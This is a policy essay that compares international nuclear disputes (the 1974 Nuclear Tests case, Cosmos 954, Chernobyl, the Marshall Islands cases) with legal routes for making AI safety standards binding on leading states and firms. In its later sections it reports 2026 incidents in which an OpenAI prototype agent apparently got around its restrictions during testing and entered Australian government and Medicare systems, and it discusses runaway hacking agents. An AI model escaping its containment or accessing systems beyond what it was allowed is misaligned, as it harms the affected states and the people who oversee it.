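In June 1973 the International Court of Justice issued an interim order, by eight votes to six, that France avoid nuclear tests that deposited fallout on Australian territory until the Court had decided Australia's case (*Nuclear Tests Case (Australia v. France) (Interim Protection)*, 1973). The judges considered it enough that Australia might later prove damage and that the damage might be irreparable, and they had not found that the fallout did any harm, according to the Court's *Summaries of Judgments*. New Zealand's prime minister asked the head of government of every UN member for support (Hansard's *French nuclear tests* mentions the message to Britain). France ignored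 the order and carried out two more series of atmospheric tests, in mid-1973 and mid-1974.

But in June 1974 the office of France's new president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, announced that France would be ready to test underground once that summer's series was over. In July he said that this round of atmospheric tests would be the last, and in October his defence minister confirmed that there would be none in 1975. Australia's attorney-general was not satisfied, because he thought France could still reverse its decision.

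The Court disagreed with him, holding in December 1974 that a state can bind itself by a public statement if it intends to be bound, even if no other state replies. It found that the French statements met this condition, so France was now legally obliged to hold no more atmospheric tests in the South Pacific. The judges concluded by nine votes to six that Australia's claim no longer had any object, and dismissed the case without deciding whether the tests had been lawful or whether the Court had jurisdiction.

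It is unclear how far the lawsuit caused France to move its tests underground. Judge Isaac Forster, who voted with the majority, saw the move as a technical step that was due anyway. But in May 1973 a French minister had told parliament that the government did not envisage any change to its test programme, and 13 months later it announced one. Better technology, a new president and foreign pressure may all have contributed. The case's clearest effect was to give Australia a legal commitment from France, rather than just a change of plan.

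France kept that commitment but continued testing underground in Polynesia until January 1996. When New Zealand tried to reopen the case in 1995, the Court refused because its 1974 judgment had dealt only with atmospheric tests. France had also made another lawsuit much harder in January 1974, when it gave notice that it was leaving the 1928 treaty and withdrew its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction.

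### A Soviet reactor in northern Canada

On 24 January 1978, Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor on board, broke up over Canada. Debris fell across the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan. The Soviet Union had given Canada no warning. Later that day its ambassador told Canadian officials that any surviving parts might land near the Aleutian Islands, off Alaska, and should not be much of a hazard. Some of the fragments searchers found in Canada were radioactive enough to kill. Moscow offered to send specialists, but Canada wanted answers about the reactor. Those answers arrived only in March and May and were incomplete.

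Canada's legal position was unusually good. Both countries had joined the 1972 Space Liability Convention, and under its rule of absolute liability Canada had to show damage but did not have to prove that anyone had been careless. In its statement of claim, Canada argued that contaminated land was damaged property and that the satellite's intrusion had violated Canadian sovereignty. The text is in *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981), which Japan's space agency, JAXA, keeps online.

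Ownership was easy to establish. The Soviet Union had told the UN of the launch two months before the crash, one fragment had Cyrillic lettering, and Soviet representatives later admitted the debris was theirs.

The search and clean-up cost Canada about C$14 million. In early 1979 it claimed C$6,041,174.70, which covered only the additional costs of the operation, not what it would have paid for staff and equipment anyway. It did not ask for interest either, according to *After the Fall*, an article in a Canadian law journal. After three rounds of talks in 1980, the Soviet Union agreed in April 1981 to pay C$3 million, about half the claim and a fifth of the total cost, without expressly accepting liability.

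Canada had a reason to settle because the convention did not guarantee a binding award. Either country could have insisted on a claims commission, but the commission's award would have been only a recommendation unless both had agreed in advance to obey it. The final payment was therefore left to negotiation, even though the convention's liability rule was very strict.

The accident also led the Soviet Union to stop launching satellites of this type for about two years and then redesign them so that the reactor's core would separate and burn up more completely. In 1992, after years of Canadian lobbying, the UN General Assembly adopted non-binding principles that states should assess a reactor's safety before launch and warn others if it is about to fall. LegaCarta's *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* lists Cosmos 954 as the convention's only application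 up to 2005.

### Chernobyl and the rules that followed

When a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine on 26 April 1986, the Soviet authorities at first said nothing in public. Other countries first learned of it from contamination in Sweden, according to the National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl*. The wind carried fallout over much of Europe, and *The Chernobyl Accident*, an American law journal article, reports that small amounts had crossed the Pacific to the United States by 6 May. Governments banned the sale of contaminated food, and some British hill farmers needed permission to sell their sheep until 2012.

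No government made a formal claim against the Soviet Union over Chernobyl, although the damage abroad was far greater than in the Canadian case. The Soviet Union belonged to neither of the two treaties on liability for nuclear accidents, and Russia signed the 1963 treaty only in May 1996, according to the environmental group Bellona (2005). Moscow had also not accepted the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice over such a claim. Many of the affected countries had reactors too, and may not have wanted a precedent that their neighbours could use against them. The affected countries bore the losses themselves. West Germany, for example, compensated its own farmers.

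The exposed states were much more successful in getting new rules. Before Chernobyl, little binding international law covered the safety of nuclear power stations. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA's *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006) explains that power stations, unlike ships and aircraft, stay in one country. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident in the United States, experts had drawn up advisory guidelines on warning and helping other countries. Within five months of Chernobyl, states turned those guidelines into two treaties, after only four months of negotiation.

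One of these treaties, the Convention on Early Notification, requires a state to warn others "forthwith" of a nuclear accident that may affect them. Under Articles 2 and 5, the state must give the time and place of the accident, then send what it knows about the cause, the radioactive release and the weather (Centre for International Law, *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, 1986). Under Article 8, if a country without nuclear activities borders a nuclear state that has not joined the convention, the International Atomic Energy Agency must, on request, study how that country could set up its own radiation monitoring. But Article 11 lets any member opt out of arbitration and the International Court of Justice, so a country that receives no warning may have nowhere to enforce its right to one.

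Rules on preventing accidents took longer. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which governments adopted in 1994, obliges members to have a regulator, license their nuclear power stations and assess their safety, but sets few technical requirements. It has no inspectors or penalties and relies on peer review, in which each country reports on its power stations and the others question it. The convention had 77 members by February 2015, according to the IAEA's *Parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety to Start Diplomatic Conference* (2015).

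In December 2013, after the meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan, Switzerland tried to add a stricter amendment that would have required countries to design nuclear power stations to prevent accidents and to avoid releases that cause long-term contamination outside the site. Existing stations would have had to pursue the same objectives through "appropriate safety improvements". Switzerland had reactors itself, so the rule would also have applied to it.

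The United States and Russia opposed the amendment, and Canada signalled that it would too. A European diplomat said the opponents saw it as "a matter of national sovereignty" (Dahl, *US, Europeans row over post-Fukushima nuclear safety step*). An American official compared the proposal to putting a Ferrari engine into a Volkswagen. The Americans also argued that ratification would take years and that some members might never ratify. Hans Wanner, head of the Swiss nuclear regulator, suspected another motive, saying in a statement that many countries feared huge costs if they had to refit old power stations (Nasralla 2015, *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact*).

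Two thirds of the members voting at a meeting in 2014 wanted a conference on the amendment. But the conference made decisions by consensus, so opponents could block the amendment, and in February 2015 it adopted the Vienna Declaration instead. The declaration keeps much of the Swiss proposal's content, but older power stations need only make improvements that are "reasonably practicable or achievable", and members promise to follow the principles "as appropriate", according to the IAEA's *Diplomatic Conference to consider a Proposal by Switzerland to amend the Convention* (2015). It creates no legal obligation, although members agreed to report on their progress in the peer reviews. Wanner nevertheless called it a success for Switzerland in a statement by his agency, ENSI, titled *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety*.

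Soviet engineers considerably modified the remaining Chernobyl-type reactors, and Lithuania closed its two, in 2004 and 2009, as a condition of joining the European Union. The closures gave Lithuania's neighbours a more definite result than the peer reviews could have required.

### The Marshall Islands against nine nuclear states

The United States tested 67 nuclear weapons between 1946 and 1958 in the Marshall Islands, which it then administered. In April 2014 the Marshall Islands, with a little over 50,000 people, filed cases at the International Court of Justice against all nine states with nuclear weapons, as the law firm Fietta reports in *ICJ declines jurisdiction in Marshall Islands nuclear weapons cases*. It accused them of failing to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires, and argued that customary international law imposed the same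 duty on states outside the treaty. It asked the Court to declare a breach and order them to comply within a year, according to the ILA Reporter's *Nuclear Disarmament Reappears at the International Court of Justice* (2017).

Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the Court's jurisdiction in advance. The other six, including the United States and China, could be sued only if they agreed, and none did.

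In October 2016 the Court dismissed the three remaining cases because it found that no dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed them. The vote in the British case was eight to eight, and the president's casting vote decided it. Under the test in the International Court of Justice's *Obligations concerning Negotiations relating to Cessation of the Nuclear Arms Race* (2016), a dispute existed only if Britain had been aware, or could not have been unaware, that the Marshall Islands accused it of breaking the law. The judges found that none of the islands' evidence met this test:

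- In 2013 the islands' foreign minister urged all nuclear states to intensify their efforts towards disarmament. This was an appeal, and it accused nobody of a breach.
- At a conference in Mexico in February 2014, the Marshall Islands said that nuclear states were failing to meet their legal obligations. But Britain was not there, and the statement did not specify what Britain had done wrong.
- The two countries had voted differently on UN disarmament resolutions. A resolution may contain many proposals, however, so a vote on it does not by itself prove a legal dispute about any one of them.
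- The lawsuit itself obviously accused Britain, but a dispute has to exist before the case begins.

The Court's vice-president, Abdulqawi Yusuf, dissented, objecting that the majority had added a new condition by requiring that a respondent be aware of the applicant's opposing view. The decision was very formalistic, since Britain could hardly have doubted the islands' view once it read the application. The law professor Alberto Alvarez-Jimenez sees the decision, like the 1974 judgment, as a sign of the Court's reluctance to deal with nuclear weapons.

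The nine nuclear-armed states kept their weapons. In 2017 Britain changed its acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction to exclude most disputes about nuclear weapons and to require six months' notice of other claims. The same year, 122 states adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

### What decided the outcomes

| Dispute | Legal basis | Had the stronger state accepted a forum? | Money paid | Conduct changed | Binding standard obtained |
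|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Tests | Customary law | Disputed; France withdrew in 1974 | None; none claimed | Yes, France moved its tests underground | A ban on French atmospheric tests in the South Pacific, through France's own statements |
| Cosmos 954 | Space Liability Convention; sovereignty | Yes, but a claims commission could only recommend | C$3 million | Partly, through a new reactor design | None; non-binding UN principles in 1992 |
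| Chernobyl | Customary law; no liability treaty covered the Soviet Union | No | None; no formal claim | Partly, through modified reactors and some closures | A duty to warn and general safety duties, but no strict design rule |
| Marshall Islands | Non-Proliferation Treaty; customary law | Three of the nine had | None; none claimed | No | None |

Access to a court explains little of this. Britain had accepted the Court's jurisdiction but gave the Marshall Islands nothing, while the Soviet Union had not accepted it but ratified both of the 1986 treaties, on warning and on assistance. How much a state had to give up fits the results better. France could develop its weapons underground, C$3 million was trivial for the Soviet government, and giving a warning takes almost no effort. Refitting old reactors would have cost billions, and the nuclear states considered disarmament a threat to their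 security. With so few cases, this is only a plausible explanation, and it is easier to see that a concession was minor after a state has made it.

Compensation depended more on the treaties already in force. Canada could use a treaty that didn't require proof of fault, but Chernobyl's victims abroad had no equivalent. Leading states don't always refuse such a rule. The United States and the Soviet Union both accepted absolute liability for space objects in 1973, when they dominated space flight. However, each was exposed to the other's satellites, and neither had yet had to pay a foreign claim under the treaty.

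The duty to warn also had an unusual advantage in 1986, because states with reactors wanted warnings too. The nuclear industry needed to regain the public's trust, and existing guidelines gave negotiators a starting point. Such an opportunity may not last. By the time the conference met in Vienna, nearly four years after Fukushima, the American industry had already spent billions on its own improvements and the United States saw no need for a new obligation.

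### How an AI accident would compare

An AI accident would probably begin in a private company, whereas the French government carried out its tests openly and on purpose. The French case is still useful where the same work can be done more safely. A laboratory can run hacking tests on an isolated network, much as France could explode bombs underground. Under the 1974 judgment, an American president could bind the United States by publicly promising that no such test would use a live internet connection, provided he intended a legal commitment. The Court narrowly interprets statements that limit a state's freedom, so calling the White House accord "morally binding" is very unlikely to be enough.

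Cosmos 954 is the most encouraging precedent for payment but the least realistic guide to proving responsibility, because an AI agent has no lasting identifier like a satellite's serial number. It might work through rented servers in several countries, and if its developer has published the model's files, anyone could have been running it. Investigators would have to identify the model, then its operator, and then the state with jurisdiction over that operator. If they were 80% sure of the model, 70% sure of the operator given the right model, and 90% sure of the state given both, they would be only about 50% sure of the whole chain. That is too little for a court and gives the host state an easy reason to refuse payment. The intrusion into the Australian database is a simpler case because Australia already attributes it to an OpenAI agent.

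A severe AI accident would resemble Chernobyl in crossing borders and in tempting the host government to keep quiet. Swedish instruments detected the Chernobyl fallout without Soviet help, but there is no equivalent monitor for a runaway AI agent, whose actions may look like an ordinary criminal's until its developer checks the logs. An early-warning treaty for AI would therefore need each host government to make its companies report accidents to it, so that it could warn other states. The treaty would also need to define clearly which activities it covers. The nuclear convention lists the facilities it covers, from reactors to waste stores, and an AI treaty could similarly list training runs and tests.

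States may also fail to bring claims over harm from AI, as they did after Chernobyl. Britain and France might hesitate to support a strict rule of liability because they have AI companies of their own. Kenya has less to fear from such a rule, but it may depend too much on American aid or technology to sue.

Exposed states could easily repeat the Marshall Islands' mistake. The Call for Control does not accuse any state of breaking the law, so under the 2016 test it would not create a legal dispute between Kenya and the United States. Neither would a vote at the UN. A short diplomatic note could create one if it named the duty of prevention and described what the American government had failed to do. The Court would still lack jurisdiction unless the United States accepted it. But if the note described a specific danger, such as hacking tests on a live connection, American officials could not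 claim after an accident that nobody had told them about it.

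## How standards could be made binding on the leading states and firms

An exposed state that cannot take the United States to court still has four options. It can set conditions for companies that sell in its market or penalise them under its own law after an accident. To address what governments owe each other, it can seek an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice or negotiate a treaty.

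### Conditions for selling in Europe

The European Union's AI Act is the most developed set of conditions on market access. It applies to any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The EU doesn't need the consent of the company's home government, just as Turkey didn't need France's in the *Lotus* case.

The strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold in South Korea and China. The developer must then:

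- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level;
- report serious incidents without undue delay;
- protect the model and the computers it runs on against theft and attack.

These duties took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test models, and order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

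A developer can leave a market instead of following its rules, so the EU's power depends on how much the developer earns there. Suppose the required tests cost $200 million a year, and a developer makes an annual profit of $5 billion in the EU and $20 million in Kenya. It would run the tests to stay in the EU, but it would leave Kenya if only Kenya required them. If fifty countries with markets the size of Kenya's enforced the same rule together, they could withhold $1 billion of profit, enough to make the developer run the tests.

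Companies have responded to regulation both by changing their products and by withholding them. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, then reopened it four weeks later after making inexpensive changes, including clearer privacy notices and a way for people to keep their data out of training. In 2024 Meta withheld its new multimodal models from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation.

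Other countries may benefit from the EU's rules without having any leverage themselves. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term *Brussels effect* for the way companies follow EU rules worldwide when making one version of a product is cheaper than making two. The effect probably works for safety tests, since a developer usually trains one model for the whole world. It works badly for incident reports, because a company can report an incident to EU regulators without telling the Kenyan government.

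### Systems that stay inside the laboratory

The main weakness of market rules is that they apply only once a model is on the market. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development before that point, which is when several of the 2026 incidents began. OpenAI said that its models entered Australian government websites while looking up answers "during an internal evaluation", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) describes the system as a prototype that got around its restrictions during training. If the system had entered a French database, OpenAI could have argued that the Act did not apply.

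The Commission could reply that it counts a model's life from the start of its main training run, and expects a developer that will sell the model in the EU to manage its risks from then on. It could add that the exclusion does not extend to "testing in real-world conditions", which might include a test on the live internet. But the Act defines that phrase as trying out a system for its intended purpose, which does not easily describe an agent that gets into a database it was not meant to enter. The EU's courts have not had time to settle either point. A model that a company builds purely for its own research would mostly fall outside the Act, and military systems are entirely exempt.

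The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten things missing from British safeguards, including controls on training, internal use and containment. The committee wants a regulator that could pause high-risk training and testing, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Such a regulator could pause work at Google DeepMind's laboratories in London but would have no power over a training run in California.

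A jurisdiction with a large market could still regulate foreign laboratories indirectly. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects drug factories abroad and can block imports from those that refuse. The EU could similarly bar a developer from selling any model there unless it let inspectors examine its unreleased models. American officials would object that this was foreign regulation on American soil, although the FDA inspects factories in India in much the same way.

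### Australia's planned law

Australia's government announced its response to the Medicare breach on 10 November 2026, five months after the agent gained access. According to a summary by the law firm Piper Alderman, *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), the government plans to impose six duties on frontier AI companies that "wish to operate in Australia". They would have to keep security controls at every stage of development and deployment, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents rapidly, publish their safety frameworks, and follow updated standards. If parliament keeps the requirement for controls during development, the law would cover more of what happens inside laboratories than the EU's does.

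A new regulator would enforce the duties with "significant penalties", and the bill is due in parliament in 2027. The government has not yet defined a frontier AI company, a serious risk or "rapidly", or said how large the penalties would be.

The reporting duty faces the least opposition. OpenAI noticed the breach in August but told Australia only on 10 September, by writing to a public mailbox that officials checked once a day. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament they would welcome a duty to report, and acknowledged that notification was at their discretion, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

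The duty will need large penalties to work. Suppose a developer finds an intrusion that nobody else has noticed, and reporting it would cost $50 million in investigations and lost business. If the developer keeps quiet, it has a 10% chance of being found out, in which case it will pay the same $50 million plus a fine. Silence is cheaper on average unless the fine is above $450 million. If a promise not to use the report against the developer cut the cost of reporting to $10 million, a fine above $50 million would be enough. An Australian parliamentary committee has recommended protections of this kind, which would still let regulators investigate on their own and impose penalties. The government did not include them when it announced the new duties, but it has agreed to explore the idea.

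The new law will probably not apply to OpenAI's conduct in June 2026, since legislatures rarely punish acts committed before a law took effect. The Australian Federal Police said it had received no formal report of a crime and had not begun a criminal investigation, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Ordinary hacking offences also fit the case poorly because they generally require that someone intended the intrusion. A government review has therefore suggested a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if its model caused harm and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it.

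Enforcing such a law against a foreign developer would be easiest inside Australia. A regulator could collect fines from the company's Australian assets or stop it from selling there. But American courts generally refuse to collect other countries' fines, and orders about conduct abroad are similarly hard to enforce. In 2024 Australia's online safety regulator wanted X to remove worldwide a video of a stabbing in a Sydney church. An Australian federal judge declined to extend a temporary order, partly because an American court was very unlikely to enforce it, and the regulator dropped the case.

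Australia does have room and power for data centres, which developers want. OpenAI is a partner in a planned 612-megawatt facility in Sydney, and Anthropic's local partner needs foreign-investment approval for a 2.16-gigawatt one in Queensland, according to a Reuters report in TimesLIVE. The government could make approval depend on compliance with the new duties. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that the committee also wants companies that train in Australia to give security agencies early access to new models. This condition would give companies another reason to train elsewhere.

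According to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026), the committee's final report envisages giving evaluators "employee-like access" to the laboratories of companies that train abroad, and suggests that the network of national AI safety institutes could carry out the evaluations. These are only recommendations, and the checks would depend on cooperation from the United States if an American institute had to carry them out.

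The American government may retaliate. Australia's ban on social media for under-16s and its levy on platforms that carry news have already angered the Trump administration, and in August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. Australia is rich enough to take that risk, but a poorer country that suffered the same breach might not be, and it would have fewer data-centre sites to bargain with.

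### How Vanuatu got its opinion

An advisory opinion avoids the problem that defeated the Marshall Islands, because no state is being sued. Under Article 96 of the UN Charter, the General Assembly may ask the International Court of Justice about any legal question. The request needs a majority of the members voting, but not the consent of any state whose conduct the Court might condemn.

The climate case began with 27 law students at the University of the South Pacific, who started campaigning for an opinion in 2019. Palau had tried to get one in 2011 but did not win enough support. Vanuatu's government took up the idea in 2021, formed a group of 18 countries from several continents to draft the question, and spent more than a year persuading others. By March 2023 over 130 states were co-sponsoring the request, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote. At the hearings in December 2024,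 96 states and 11 international organisations spoke. The Court answered in July 2025, six years after the students began.

The request asked what states must do to protect the climate and what legal consequences follow for those that have caused significant harm. It did not name the United States or China, so governments could support it without accusing either.

A request about AI could copy this structure:

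1. What must states do under international law to prevent significant harm to other states from the development, testing and use of highly capable AI systems under their jurisdiction or control?
2. What are the legal consequences for a state that fails to do so?

The words "development" and "testing" would be very important because they would cover accidents that market rules may miss. The judges could settle whether the duty of prevention covers harm caused through software, whether a host state must assess a dangerous test beforehand, and whether a state that has suffered no damage may complain. They would be very unlikely to specify a computing threshold or a particular test.

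The opinion would not be binding, but any existing duty that the Court identified would be. Exposed states could cite the opinion in negotiations and diplomatic notes, and national judges could use it in lawsuits against developers. An opinion may put pressure on even a powerful state. In 2019 the Court advised Britain to end its administration of the Chagos Islands as rapidly as possible. Britain rejected the advice at first, then in 2025 signed a treaty to hand sovereignty to Mauritius. But Israel did not take down its wall in the West Bank after the Court declared it unlawful in 2004.

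Asking the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion also risks an inconclusive answer. In 1994 the General Assembly asked it whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons was ever lawful. Two years later the judges split seven to seven on the main question. The president's casting vote decided it, but the answer left open whether a state could use the weapons when its survival was at stake. An equally uncertain opinion on AI would help the United States more than Kenya. The judges would have less agreed science to rely on than they had for their climate opinion. States that put access first might also insist on a third question about their right to the technology.

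### What an international institution would need

Founding the international institution that the signatories of the Call for Control have in mind would not by itself make its standards binding. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the model that Norway's prime minister suggested, issues safety standards that states are mostly free to ignore. Its inspectors rely on agreements with individual countries, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges only members without nuclear weapons to accept full inspections. The five recognised nuclear powers open some civilian sites voluntarily. If an AI agency followed the same pattern, it could require inspections in states without frontier AI, such as Kenya, but would need the consent of the United States to inspect sites in California.

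To bind the leading states, governments would need a treaty that required every member to write the standards into its own law and admit inspectors. Both the United States and China would have to ratify it. In the United States, ratification normally requires the votes of two thirds of the Senate, so 34 senators can block a treaty.

The treaty would also need a quick way to update its standards. Under the main convention on safety at sea, most technical amendments take effect on a set date unless objections come from more than a third of the members, or from members that together own at least half the world's merchant shipping. An AI treaty could copy this, but the leading states might ask to weight objections by computing power. The United States, which has most of the known capacity, could then block any update alone.

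### The deadline at the end of 2026

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), organised by Niki Iliadis and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do or be used for, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". More than 300 prominent people signed it, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as did the Chinese developer Z.ai.

The campaign leaves the choice of red lines to scientists and diplomats. Its examples include giving an AI system authority to launch nuclear weapons and releasing uncontrolled hacking agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure. Clear prohibitions like these are probably easier to agree on than a full set of safety tests, since developers would have to give up less.

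Governments will almost certainly miss the deadline. In early December 2026 they had not publicly begun to negotiate a treaty, and the next UN dialogue on AI was not due until May 2027. Even the treaty on warning other states of nuclear accidents took five months after Chernobyl. The Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force more than four years after it opened for signature.

### A treaty led by Washington and Beijing

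*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) offers a complete draft agreement that would stop the development of AI much smarter than people, possibly for decades. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that thinks such AI would probably cause human extinction.

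The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. The ban would start at a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and would have stopped DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Members would also restrict research into better training methods, because these could let developers build equally capable models with less computing power and so stay under the limits.

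To check compliance, members would find and track advanced AI chips. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would reach well beyond the largest companies. Inspectors would be on site until engineers had developed tamper-resistant monitoring for the chips themselves.

An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement. Scher and colleagues want few governments on it so that it can change the rules quickly, though it may admit other powerful states or those with particular leverage over AI. Members would first offer outside states incentives to join, such as security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. If these failed, members could impose economic sanctions. The coalition would aim to bring in every potential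 developer or suppress its work enough that it posed no threat.

For Kenya, the result would be mixed. The draft would bind the two leading states to a far stricter standard than anything the Call for Control asks for, and people could still use existing AI. But Kenya would have little say in it and could face sanctions for refusing. Training a copy of the small Llama 3 model behind Nigeria's N-ATLaS would take more than 10²² operations and so need the coalition's approval, which is almost exactly the gatekeeping that Pakistan's foreign minister feared.

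Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. They centre it on the United States and China partly because a pause by either alone would only let others catch up. Their design therefore first needs the consent of the two governments that exposed states are trying to persuade.

### If a leading state refuses

None of the four options would bind an unwilling United States or China to a detailed standard.

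| Option | Legal basis | Leverage needed | Could it bind a leading state that refuses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market access | The importing country's own law | A market the developer would not give up | No, but it can bind the state's companies if they sell there |
| National law after harm | The injured country's own law | Local assets, customers or data-centre permits | No, but it can penalise companies within reach |
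| Advisory opinion | Article 96 of the UN Charter | A majority in the General Assembly | It can clarify duties the state already has, without enforcing them |
| Treaty or institution | The consent of each member | Enough to make joining worthwhile | No |

Binding the companies may be enough in many cases, but a determined government can stop its companies from cooperating with foreign regulators. China's data security law already forbids organisations to hand data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement bodies without official approval. The United States could use export controls to keep foreign evaluators away from unreleased models. A company in this position would have to break its home country's law or leave the foreign market, and it would most likely obey its home government, which can arrest its executives.

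Exposed states would have a better chance of binding the leading states and firms if they signed a treaty among themselves and used access to their markets to enforce it. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, required its members to ban imports of those chemicals from countries that had not joined. Staying out became expensive, and every country eventually joined. A similar AI treaty could close its members' markets to any developer that refused a common set of tests and inspections, whether or not the developer's government had signed.

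Together the members could be powerful, since countries other than the United States and China produce about 57% of world output at market exchange rates. But keeping them united would be hard. Japan, India, France and Britain have not even signed the Call for Control, and each member would be tempted to let in a good American model while the others kept it out. The Montreal Protocol is also an imperfect precedent, because it had American support from the start and the industry it regulated was developing substitutes.

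Trade pressure would work only on companies that want to sell abroad. It would do little to constrain a military programme or a Chinese developer that gives its models away and earns its money at home. To bind either, exposed states would still need the host government's agreement.
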